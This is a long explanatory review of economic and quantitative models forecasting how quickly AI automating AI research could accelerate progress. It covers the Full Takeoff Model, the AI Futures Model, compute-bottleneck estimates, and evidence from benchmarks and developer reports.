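If the first doubling takes six months (D) and each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before (b), infinitely many doublings would take 20 months in total. The modellers call this a taste-only singularity. If b is 1.2, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, and ten doublings take about 13 years. They ignore the limits of intelligence when they calculate b, but in the full model these limits eventually stop the acceleration.

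With Lifland's December 2025 settings, the median b was 1.2. Doublings sped up in 38% of simulations, and b was below 0.7 in 17%. More recent settings produce faster progress. Before adding new data, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives a 51% chance of a taste-only singularity and a median date for superintelligence of mid-2030. Takeoff can also be quick without such a singularity, because the developer keeps adding compute.

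Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that going from the Automated Coder to TED-AI would take 1.5 years without regulation or a deliberate slowdown. Superintelligence would take longer. In December 2025 the project's model, with Lifland's settings, gave a 26% chance of reaching it within a year of the Automated Coder and 43% within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the rest of the economy.

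The 1.5 years and Davidson's median takeoff of about three years start at different points, so the shorter figure isn't evidence that takeoff will be twice as fast as he expected. Davidson's interval starts when AI can do 20% of the world's cognitive work. The AI Futures Model's interval starts with an Automated Coder, and the model doesn't estimate what share of that work an Automated Coder could do.

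### How far to trust the AI Futures Model

The model's history is a reason for caution. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of fast AI progress, along with an earlier forecasting model. With median settings, that model forecast that AI would match a team of superb programmers by January 2027. The new version moved the date to December 2031.

Correcting the way the model handled AI's effect on research speed accounted for about two of the five years. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, and it didn't account for ideas getting harder to find. A programming error also exaggerated how much early AI helps. Slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, as did including experiment compute. Revised estimates of the time-horizon trend and other inputs added the last year. The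 modellers acknowledged that redesigning the model had changed their views more than new evidence had.

Kokotajlo is uneasy about relying so much on time horizons, though he considers them the best single source of evidence. The people METR timed as a baseline seem to have been more skilled on the longer tasks. Longer tasks also cost far more to create and test, and he worried that METR might have to stop measuring by 2027. Forecasts of TED-AI and superintelligence are weaker still, because the model converts ability at AI research into general ability only very roughly.

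Another concern is the complexity of the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight. If compute and algorithms keep improving at their current rates, its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. In most of its simulations, AI becomes between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035. The researcher behind it concluded that very powerful AI could arrive in the 2030s even if AI never fully automated coding or surpassed people's research taste. The simpler model shows that a forecast of rapid progress doesn't require all 33 parameters. But both models extend recent growth in compute and algorithms, so both could be wrong if that growth doesn't continue.

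### When feedback outweighs diminishing returns

The AI Futures Model follows software research inside one developer and leaves out most of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network in which discoveries and automation in one field make research in others more productive. For example, better software helps design better chips, and better chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software.

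A second feedback loop runs through the economy, because higher output funds more research. Both loops face diminishing returns as ideas get harder to find. The paper derives a condition for explosive growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. The technological and economic loops together must be stronger than the drag from diminishing returns.

A simplified case with only software and hardware shows why the loops have to be added together. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software leads, through software research alone, to a further improvement of s%. Let h be the equivalent figure for hardware. If both are below 1, each field's progress would fade without the other. Now let a be the percentage by which a 1% improvement in software raises hardware, and let c be the effect in the opposite direction. Growth accelerates if:

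a × c > (1 − s) × (1 − h)

With s at 0.8 and h at 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.1. Cross-effects of 0.4 and 0.3 are enough, because their product is 0.12. The closer software comes to sustaining itself, the smaller the cross-effects need to be. If s rises to 0.95 and h stays at 0.5, the right-hand side falls to 0.025. The network could also include output as a third part, since output funds research in both fields.

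Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. In the simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. As with the taste-only singularity, this happens because an endless series of ever-shorter doublings fits into a finite time.

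No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equations must stop describing reality before that point. Under the model's assumptions, nothing in the feedback loops would stop growth from accelerating during those six years, but the result doesn't show how far growth would get before it ran into physical limits. The simulation also starts from the full automation of software research, so putting calendar dates on the six years requires a separate forecast of when that will happen.

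Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks, the obvious objection, don't change the result as long as AI keeps automating further tasks fast enough. If automation stopped partway, the remaining human tasks would limit output, as in the Full Takeoff Model, and growth would slow. The conclusion therefore depends on how quickly AI automates the remaining tasks, which we can't infer from the condition for explosive growth.

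### The models compared

| Model | Main driver | Feedback loops | Held fixed | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Effective compute, with requirements based on the brain | AI speeds up chip and software research; growth pays for larger training runs | Compute requirements; growth of research spending before and after wake-up; technology outside AI | Full automation in 2043 and a takeoff of about three years (medians) |
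| GATE | Investment chosen for its future returns | Automation raises output, which pays for more chips and research | Compute requirements; ρ; technology outside AI | Compute investment above 10% of world output; most tasks automated within two decades |
| AI Futures Model | Time horizon as a function of effective compute | AI coding and research taste speed up software research | Projected growth of the developer's compute and staff | Automated Coder in mid-2028 or mid-2030 (medians); about 1.5 years from there to TED-AI |
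| Davidson and colleagues' network model | Automation of research in linked fields | Discoveries help other fields; higher output pays for research | Share of work automated in the headline simulation | Condition for explosive growth; singularity within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of other work |

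## Whether limited compute would stop AI from speeding up AI research

Acceleration in the network model comes partly from better chips and higher output, both of which take years to build up. The fastest takeoffs depend on a narrower loop, in which AI improves algorithms and the better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. If this loop is strong enough, acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour or physical compute. Sceptics doubt that a fixed stock of chips could run enough experiments to keep the loop going. Calibrations from September and October 2026 disagree on whether the loop is strong enough, and neither establishes how much a shortage of experiments would slow it.

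### When better AI outruns harder ideas

Most models of the loop start from an equation by the economist Charles Jones:

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the amount it improves per year, L is research labour and δ sets the overall pace. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find.

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as developers can hire. Once AI can do it, L depends on A, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If C is the compute available to run them, L = C × A. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, puts this into the equation and gets:

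Ȧ = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 15%. If the two values are swapped, each doubling lowers it by 13%.

Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, while most forecasters use it for the returns to research effort, λ/β. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 under either definition, but the values aren't interchangeable. In the example, the exponent is 1.2 and the returns are 1.4. Below, r means λ/β.

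Daniel Eth and Davidson illustrate the condition in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. In their example, a single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so that the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (two, then six, then 18), the first three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and an endless series of doublings fits into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the one before.

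Progress can still be fast for a while if r is below 1. Suppose efficiency doubles in the first month after AI takes over the research. With r at 0.7 and no duplicated work, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in just under a year. With r at 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

Forecasters estimate r by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in research effort, as Davidson did for the Full Takeoff Model. Forethought cites Epoch AI's estimates, which have a median of 1.4 for image recognition, with a 90% interval of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

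Most of these are above 1, but the inputs are hard to measure. The image-recognition estimate uses the number of researchers in the field, which leaves out both the compute they used for experiments and the ideas they borrowed from elsewhere. Such borrowing is common in AI. The Transformer, for example, relies on residual connections, a technique from computer vision.

### A fixed supply of experiments

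The loop so far needs only AI labour, but research also takes experiment compute, K. Economists therefore replace L in Jones's equation with research effort, which combines the two. A common choice is the constant-elasticity formula that the Full Takeoff Model uses to combine tasks. With equal weights, it is:

research effort = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If K and L both start at 1, research effort also starts at 1. If ρ is negative and L grows without limit while K stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks to zero and research effort approaches (½)^(1/ρ). With ρ at −0.4, this limit is 2^2.5, so an unlimited number of AI researchers would do only about 5.7 times as much research as before. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), is about 0.7 in this case.

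| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Maximum rise in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2x |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32x |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102x |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024x |
| 0 | 1 | No limit |

As research effort approaches its maximum, further gains in efficiency barely increase it, but ideas keep getting harder to find. The growth rate of efficiency, A, is then proportional to A^(−β). If β is 0.5, that rate falls 29% each time efficiency doubles.

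The slowdown starts well before research effort reaches the maximum. Let s be the percentage by which research effort rises when labour rises 1%. With equal weights:

s = L^ρ / (K^ρ + L^ρ)

Progress accelerates only while r × s is above 1. At the start s is ½, so acceleration requires r to be above 2. If ρ is −0.4 and labour grows tenfold, s falls to 0.28. Even with r at 3.5, the highest of the estimates above, acceleration would stop after about a tenfold gain in efficiency.

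Davidson quotes Epoch AI's version of this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so it used an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. It concluded that self-sustaining acceleration would end before efficiency had improved by even one order of magnitude (OOM). Davidson wasn't sure how Epoch AI had reached that figure, but the calculation above gives a similar answer.

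Limited compute can prevent acceleration even without imposing a maximum. If ρ is 0, s stays constant, and it equals labour's share of research spending if developers spend their money efficiently. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models went on researchers' salaries. If s is one third, r must be above 3 for AI research to accelerate. Multiplying by s reduces the image-recognition estimate of r from 1.4 to about 0.5, and only one of Epoch AI's five central estimates, the one for logic problems, stays above 1.

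### Davidson's reply

Economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. AI could raise that ratio in AI research by several orders of magnitude, and Davidson, in his note for Forethought, calls extrapolating that far heroic. The formula wasn't designed for such a range, and nobody has tested it there.

Bottlenecks also tend to be weaker in estimates that cover longer periods. Charles Jones has suggested that businesses need time to find methods that suit a new mix of workers and equipment. A factory that suddenly doubles its workforce can't use the new workers well at first, but it can reorganise over the years. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks. They could, for example, run smaller experiments or stop unpromising ones early.

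The economic estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times faster. With ρ at −0.4, no amount of labour could speed up progress more than 5.7 times. The survey suggests that AI researchers don't believe in that limit, but it is weak evidence for a particular value of ρ, because there were so few respondents and they had to imagine something they had never seen.

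Davidson's most important point is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then grow in proportion to A, and in this formula doubling both inputs doubles research effort, whatever the value of ρ. The condition for acceleration is again that λ is greater than β, as it would be if experiments were not a constraint.

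One objection is that developers need experiments close in size to their largest training runs, because methods that work in small models may fail in large ones. Greater efficiency doesn't increase the number of these near-frontier experiments that developers can run. Davidson replies that this number has fallen over the past decade, because the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence that near-frontier experiments aren't strictly necessary. However, the number of researchers also grew in those years, and their work may have made up for having fewer such experiments.

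Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. He argues that if ρ is in that range, limited compute makes little difference to the pace of research until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. He considers a maximum speed-up below 10 times implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, based on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help.

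Keeping up a fast pace is easier than continuing to accelerate, though. With ρ at −0.2 and labour up a thousandfold, research effort is about 10 times its starting level, but s has fallen to 0.2. Progress would then accelerate further only if r were above 5, unless experiments had also come to need less compute. Davidson's case for an acceleration lasting several OOMs therefore depends heavily on experiments needing less compute or researchers becoming smarter. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that efficiency gains alone will raise effective training compute by at least five OOMs in less than a year.

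### Two answers from the same data

AI companies' own choices offer more relevant evidence than manufacturing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. Over this period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute is a good substitute for labour, companies should have responded by using a lot more compute per researcher. They fitted this equation:

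ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If σ is 2, halving the price of compute relative to wages quadruples the compute used per employee and raises compute's share of spending. If σ is 0.5, compute per employee rises by only about 40% and its share of spending falls. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which means the two are easy to substitute. At that value, s would rise towards 1 as AI labour became plentiful, and limited compute wouldn't prevent acceleration.

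Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis, replacing raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which they calculated by dividing a company's research compute by the compute of its training runs. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra near-frontier experiments, and self-sustaining acceleration is possible only if ideas get easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

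The estimates conflict because they use different prices for compute, and those prices moved in opposite directions. A FLOP became cheaper relative to wages, but a near-frontier experiment became more expensive because training runs grew faster than the price of a FLOP fell. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. This suggests that compute is replacing labor if its price fell, but that companies can't do without it if its price rose.

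The data can't show which version is right. No company published its research compute over the whole period, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second estimate most, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Their staff numbers also include people who don't do research, and they estimated many wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

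They checked the results in several ways and found them qualitatively similar, but the first estimate varies enough to cross the threshold of 1. It is 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and 0.89 with another way of calculating compute prices. The second estimate stays at or below about zero in these checks. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the largest algorithmic gains depend on scale also gives some support to the near-frontier version, although their experiments were small.

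Experiments inside AI companies could provide better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Because this is expensive, a company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. It could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still. Researchers could also test whether improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones, though only the few developers with enough chips could do this at the frontier.

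### Getting more from each experiment

AI could also ease a shortage of compute by choosing better experiments. TasteVal, the Jaffe and Sherburn benchmark mentioned earlier with the AI Futures Model, measures this ability separately from coding. The AI under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while another model, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The benchmark has eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or modelling people's preferences, and each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the tasks, at least two per task, and the AI is compared with the best human attempt at each.

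A model's score is its compute multiplier, which is 2 if the model needs half as many chip-hours as an expert to reach the same result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Among frontier models, the multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

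In the constant-elasticity formula, a higher multiplier has the same effect as a larger K, so if AI's choice of experiments keeps improving, the limit on research effort rises even with the same number of chips. Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into the AI Futures Model, a substitution they call naive, and assumed that the recent trend continues. This raised the probability of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

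There is good reason to treat this acceleration cautiously. Recent models have become much quicker at matching a good human result, but they have pulled ahead of it much more slowly. The quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period, with no acceleration. The tasks also give quick feedback and are easy to score, and the researchers set the problems in advance, so the benchmark doesn't measure skill at choosing which problems to work on. Finally, experiments on a single chip can't show whether AI can do without near-frontier experiments.

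### How strong the loop is now

All the estimates so far depend on an assumed formula for how compute and labour combine. Cunningham and colleagues instead break the loop into three quantities that a company could measure without knowing the formula. In their September 2026 calibration, acceleration sustains itself if the product of these is greater than 1:

- the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort
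- the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- the number of ECI points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7

Efficiency is assumed to grow 3x a year. Staff and experiment compute have also grown roughly 3x a year, so the first quantity, the growth of efficiency relative to these inputs, is about 1. The last quantity is the number of ECI points gained each time training compute grows by a factor of e. It is estimated at 6.5 from the relationship between ECI scores and training compute, or about 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. For the product of the three quantities to reach 1, the remaining one must be at least 1/6.5, which means that each additional ECI point must raise research productivity by at least about 15%. A shortage of experiments would make the actual gain per point smaller, because more capable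 AI would then add less to research.

One estimate of how close AI companies are to the threshold compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies of the earlier period hadn't shown that AI made engineers any more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

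Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, partly because it is self-reported. Faster engineering also doesn't speed up research by the same amount, since labour is only one input to research. But 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful, so the latest models may add more per point. They conclude that acceleration isn't yet self-sustaining but could soon become so.

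That conclusion is sensitive to how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. If it grew 10x a year instead of 3x, the first quantity would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% observed. But if total research effort is growing faster than 3x a year, the returns to it are lower than the calibration assumes, and the threshold is higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

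The paper's other figures allow a rough check. Older research on trading training compute for inference compute implies that improving an AI researcher by one ECI point is as useful as running 15% to 30% more copies of it. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, research productivity rises by that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. To reach the 15% threshold, that share would have to be about half if the gain is 30%, and all of it if the gain is 15%. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

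The calibration also assumes that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equivalent increase in training compute would. This might not hold for algorithms whose benefits depend on scale. In an extreme case that the paper describes, capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A measures how good the algorithms are. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't raise capability until the developer gets more chips.

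Even if acceleration becomes self-sustaining, it may not last long. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process infinitely efficient would only double overall efficiency. Similarly, if the code that runs on the chips already uses 50% of their capacity, research can at most double its efficiency. AI is likely to make the most progress in areas where results are easy to check, and some of those areas may have little room left for improvement.

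### Better researchers as well as more of them

In Jones's equation, enough copies of a weak AI researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

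His model, published in October 2026, divides AI research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. When AI technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η%, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. Self-sustaining acceleration requires both of these to be true:

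λη / β > 1

λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Rapid progress in efficiency can't make up for slow progress in capability, or vice versa. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people eventually limit overall progress, as in the Full Takeoff Model. If only capability improves, the developer has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

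The value of σ determines how much automating another task raises research output. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, halving the share of tasks that only people can do raises the maximum possible output almost sixfold. But output approaches that maximum only if there is enough efficient AI labour to do the automated tasks.

Tadepalli takes efficiency growth from published estimates. For capability, he combines the growth of METR's time horizons with the distribution of how long research tasks take people. His central estimates are 3.45 for the capability ratio (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for the efficiency ratio (0.45 to 2.52). The efficiency ratio is the lower of the two in 80% of simulations, and both ratios exceed 1 in 49%.

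Learning how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Cunningham and colleagues used a different method, but their conclusion depends on the same poorly measured rate.

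Tadepalli's model counts only the inference compute for running AI researchers. He deliberately leaves out shortages of experiment and training compute, so his 49% probability of acceleration doesn't account for those bottlenecks. The model addresses whether AI can replace human thinking in research, not whether that would be enough to accelerate it. If experiments are an important constraint, the probability should be lower.

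Other forecasts vary widely. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is about full automation of AI research, which need not speed up progress if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

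### How quickly one improvement can lead to the next

The equations assume that an improvement helps research as soon as somebody finds it. In practice, a developer has to design, train and test a new model before it can contribute. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time one cycle of improvement takes, and he shows that it determines whether growth can become infinite even in theory.

If each round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so AI can't reach a singularity however large the improvements are. The taste-only singularity fits an infinite number of rounds into a finite time, which requires the rounds to shorten quickly enough. Halving their length each time is enough, but if they take one year, then half a year, then a third of a year, and so on, the total time grows without limit.

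Progress can accelerate a great deal without becoming infinite. If A starts at 10 and is squared in each year-long round, it reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, but it is still finite after any number of years. So observers couldn't infer a coming singularity from monthly growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30%.

How short a round can get depends on what AI is improving. A change to the software tools around a model can take effect in seconds, better pre-training takes months, and a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades. The quickest changes affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so Ord expects them to run out soon if the model itself doesn't improve.

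Eth and Davidson treated training time and limited experiments as the two main obstacles to acceleration. In the Forethought report, they suggested that AI could use efficiency gains to shorten training. If efficiency rises eightfold, a developer can train an equally good model on the same chips in 11 days instead of three months. But with compute fixed, the developer has to divide each gain between training faster and training a more capable model. If it uses the whole gain to save time, the new model is no better than the last one.

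Ord thinks the time needed to develop each generation of AI will probably fall to a minimum and stay there. The growth rate would climb as AI took over the work from people, level off much higher than before, and finally decline as algorithms approached their limits. Growth would accelerate only during the transition from human speed to machine speed. How much AI improved during that transition would depend on how far developers could shorten each generation and how much they gained from each one.

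## How the forecasts compare with what has happened

Nobody can score a takeoff forecast until takeoff is over, but forecasters can already check how fast effective compute has grown, whether AI's abilities have improved as smoothly as they do in the models, and whether AI has sped up AI research. Effective compute has grown much faster than Davidson assumed in 2023. AI's abilities have kept improving, and the improvement has been faster since 2024. At Anthropic, progress appears to be about twice as fast as it was a year earlier, mostly because of the company's own AI.

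### Inputs grew faster than Davidson assumed

In the original interactive version of Davidson's model, effective compute grew about 2.5x a year before AI began to contribute much. A February 2025 update, which Sarma and colleagues cite, raised this to about 12x, using Epoch AI's estimates from that time.

| Input | Original model | February 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest run | about 1.9x a year | 4x |
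| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3x a year | 3x |
| Effective compute | 2.5x a year | 12x |
| Time to gain four OOMs, with no help from AI | 10 years | 3.7 years |

The last row divides Davidson's four-OOM gap by the yearly gain, which is 0.40 OOMs at 2.5x and 1.08 at 12x. Algorithmic progress and physical compute contributed about equally to the error, with faster growth in the first adding 0.36 OOMs a year and faster growth in the second adding 0.32.

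Davidson had faster figures available. He wrote in his summary that software was already doubling roughly once a year, but his simulation had it doubling every two and a half years. In his simple model without AI feedback, growth started at about 5x a year, then fell to 2.5x once developers could no longer increase the share of the world's chips used in one training run. Even 5x is less than half the rate in the update.

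Investors also moved earlier than he expected. According to Sarma and colleagues, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure long before anyone could show that AI had reached his "wake-up" point. This fits GATE's far-sighted planner better than a fixed wake-up point. The forecasts themselves may also have caused some of the spending. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, much as Moore's law became a shared schedule for chipmakers, so fast growth in inputs isn't independent evidence that the forecasts are right.

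### Why the update predicts full automation around 2030

The forecast moved from about 2040 to about 2030. Updated trend data account for only about half of that change, though Sarma and colleagues attribute all of it to the data. The rest comes from a new guess about how much compute full automation needs.

| Change to the interactive model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
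| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The new requirement is based on a judgement that the best AI of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. That judgement rests partly on METR tests in which AI did about as well on research engineering as human experts given four hours. The update put those models at roughly 10^27 effective FLOP and kept Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP. This gave a requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude below Davidson's 10^36.

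The 2.5% figure matters little. Starting from 1% would raise the requirement by at most a factor of five, or about eight months of growth at 12x a year. The gap of six orders of magnitude matters more, because nobody has measured it and a gap of eight would add nearly two years. The update also uses AI's share of research tasks to set the requirement for the whole economy. Davidson thought research would be easier to automate than other work, so 2 × 10^32 may be too low.

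The update then assumed that growth in compute and algorithms would slow from 2025, and set out three scenarios. Full automation arrives in 2026 in the aggressive scenario, in 2027 or 2028 in the central one, and around 2035 in the conservative one. The headline date of 2030 is the average of the three.

Takeoff starts ten years earlier in the updated model than in the original, in 2026 instead of 2036, but is only one to two years shorter. Going from 20% to 100% of research tasks takes two to three years, compared with four in the original. Faster inputs shorten takeoff less than they do in the calculation without feedback because AI already accounted for much of the acceleration in the original model.

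### Abilities sped up in 2024

Davidson assumed that AI's abilities improve continuously with research effort. METR's time horizons are broadly consistent with this, since they have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, though the pace has changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, against about 196 days over the whole period, and later estimates are around four months.

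Steady growth in physical compute can't explain this acceleration, because training compute had been growing at about 5x a year since 2020. Algorithmic progress may have sped up when developers began training models to reason at length. Alternatively, each doubling of the horizon may need less effective compute than the one before, as the AI Futures Model assumes by default. A burst of algorithmic progress could run out, but if each doubling is easier than the last, the horizon would keep accelerating even if the inputs grew at a steady rate.

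The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows the same acceleration. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. On the conversion mentioned earlier, 15 points correspond to about a tenfold increase in compute, so the index implies that effective compute has been growing about 10x a year, close to the update's 12x. The conversion is rough, though. Growth in the index hasn't sped up again since. Epoch AI scores GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167, a rise of about 16 points a year.

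Both measures are hard to use for the most capable models. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that AI might complete week-long projects by late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent acceleration continued. In spring 2026, METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would have reached a 40-hour work week within about half a year. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't tell whether that happened.

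The ECI has the same faults as the benchmarks it combines. Sarma and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option in MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. They also describe research by Schaeffer and colleagues in which abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew turned out to improve smoothly under a finer scoring method. This partly supports Davidson's assumption, but a smooth curve may also partly reflect how people chose to score the tests. An employer who needs a task done correctly every time may still see a jump.

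### The awkward case of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which fits poorly with a forecasting model in which AI progress depends on the size of the largest training run.

Davidson's formula for effective compute can accommodate this if algorithmic efficiency rose by more than physical compute fell. But forecasters infer efficiency from results, so the formula would fit any level of GPT-5 performance, and the fit is not evidence for the model. Efficiency also differs between companies, while Davidson's simulation uses a single level for the whole world. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 are similarly capable, but their training compute differs fivefold, which equals almost a year and a half of efficiency gains at 3x a year.

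Reinforcement learning is a plausible reason for the gain. A model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, say recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on this kind of fast, checkable feedback. A developer that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that part a hundredfold while only doubling the total. But once reinforcement learning takes up half the training compute, it can't keep growing faster than the total for long. Forecasters who extrapolate from the early years could mistake a one-off gain for a permanently faster trend.

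Longer thinking at inference can make up for less training, so an AI's test score depends partly on how much compute the testers allow. The standard version of Davidson's model leaves this out. If developers rely on long thinking, they also have less compute left to run additional copies, which affects how much research the AI can do.

Developers also choose how large to make their largest run. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train, while OpenAI spent $7 billion on compute in 2024. A developer that spends about 6% of its compute budget on one run can probably afford a much larger one, so GPT-5 doesn't show that training compute had reached a limit. OpenAI may have found that larger runs were bringing smaller improvements, or it may have had a better use for the chips that year. A much larger run using the newer methods would help to settle this.

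### Whether AI has sped up AI research

The developers' own figures for automation have risen very quickly. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Anthropic describes this as work that Claude "leads" (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), and used its own models to rate it.

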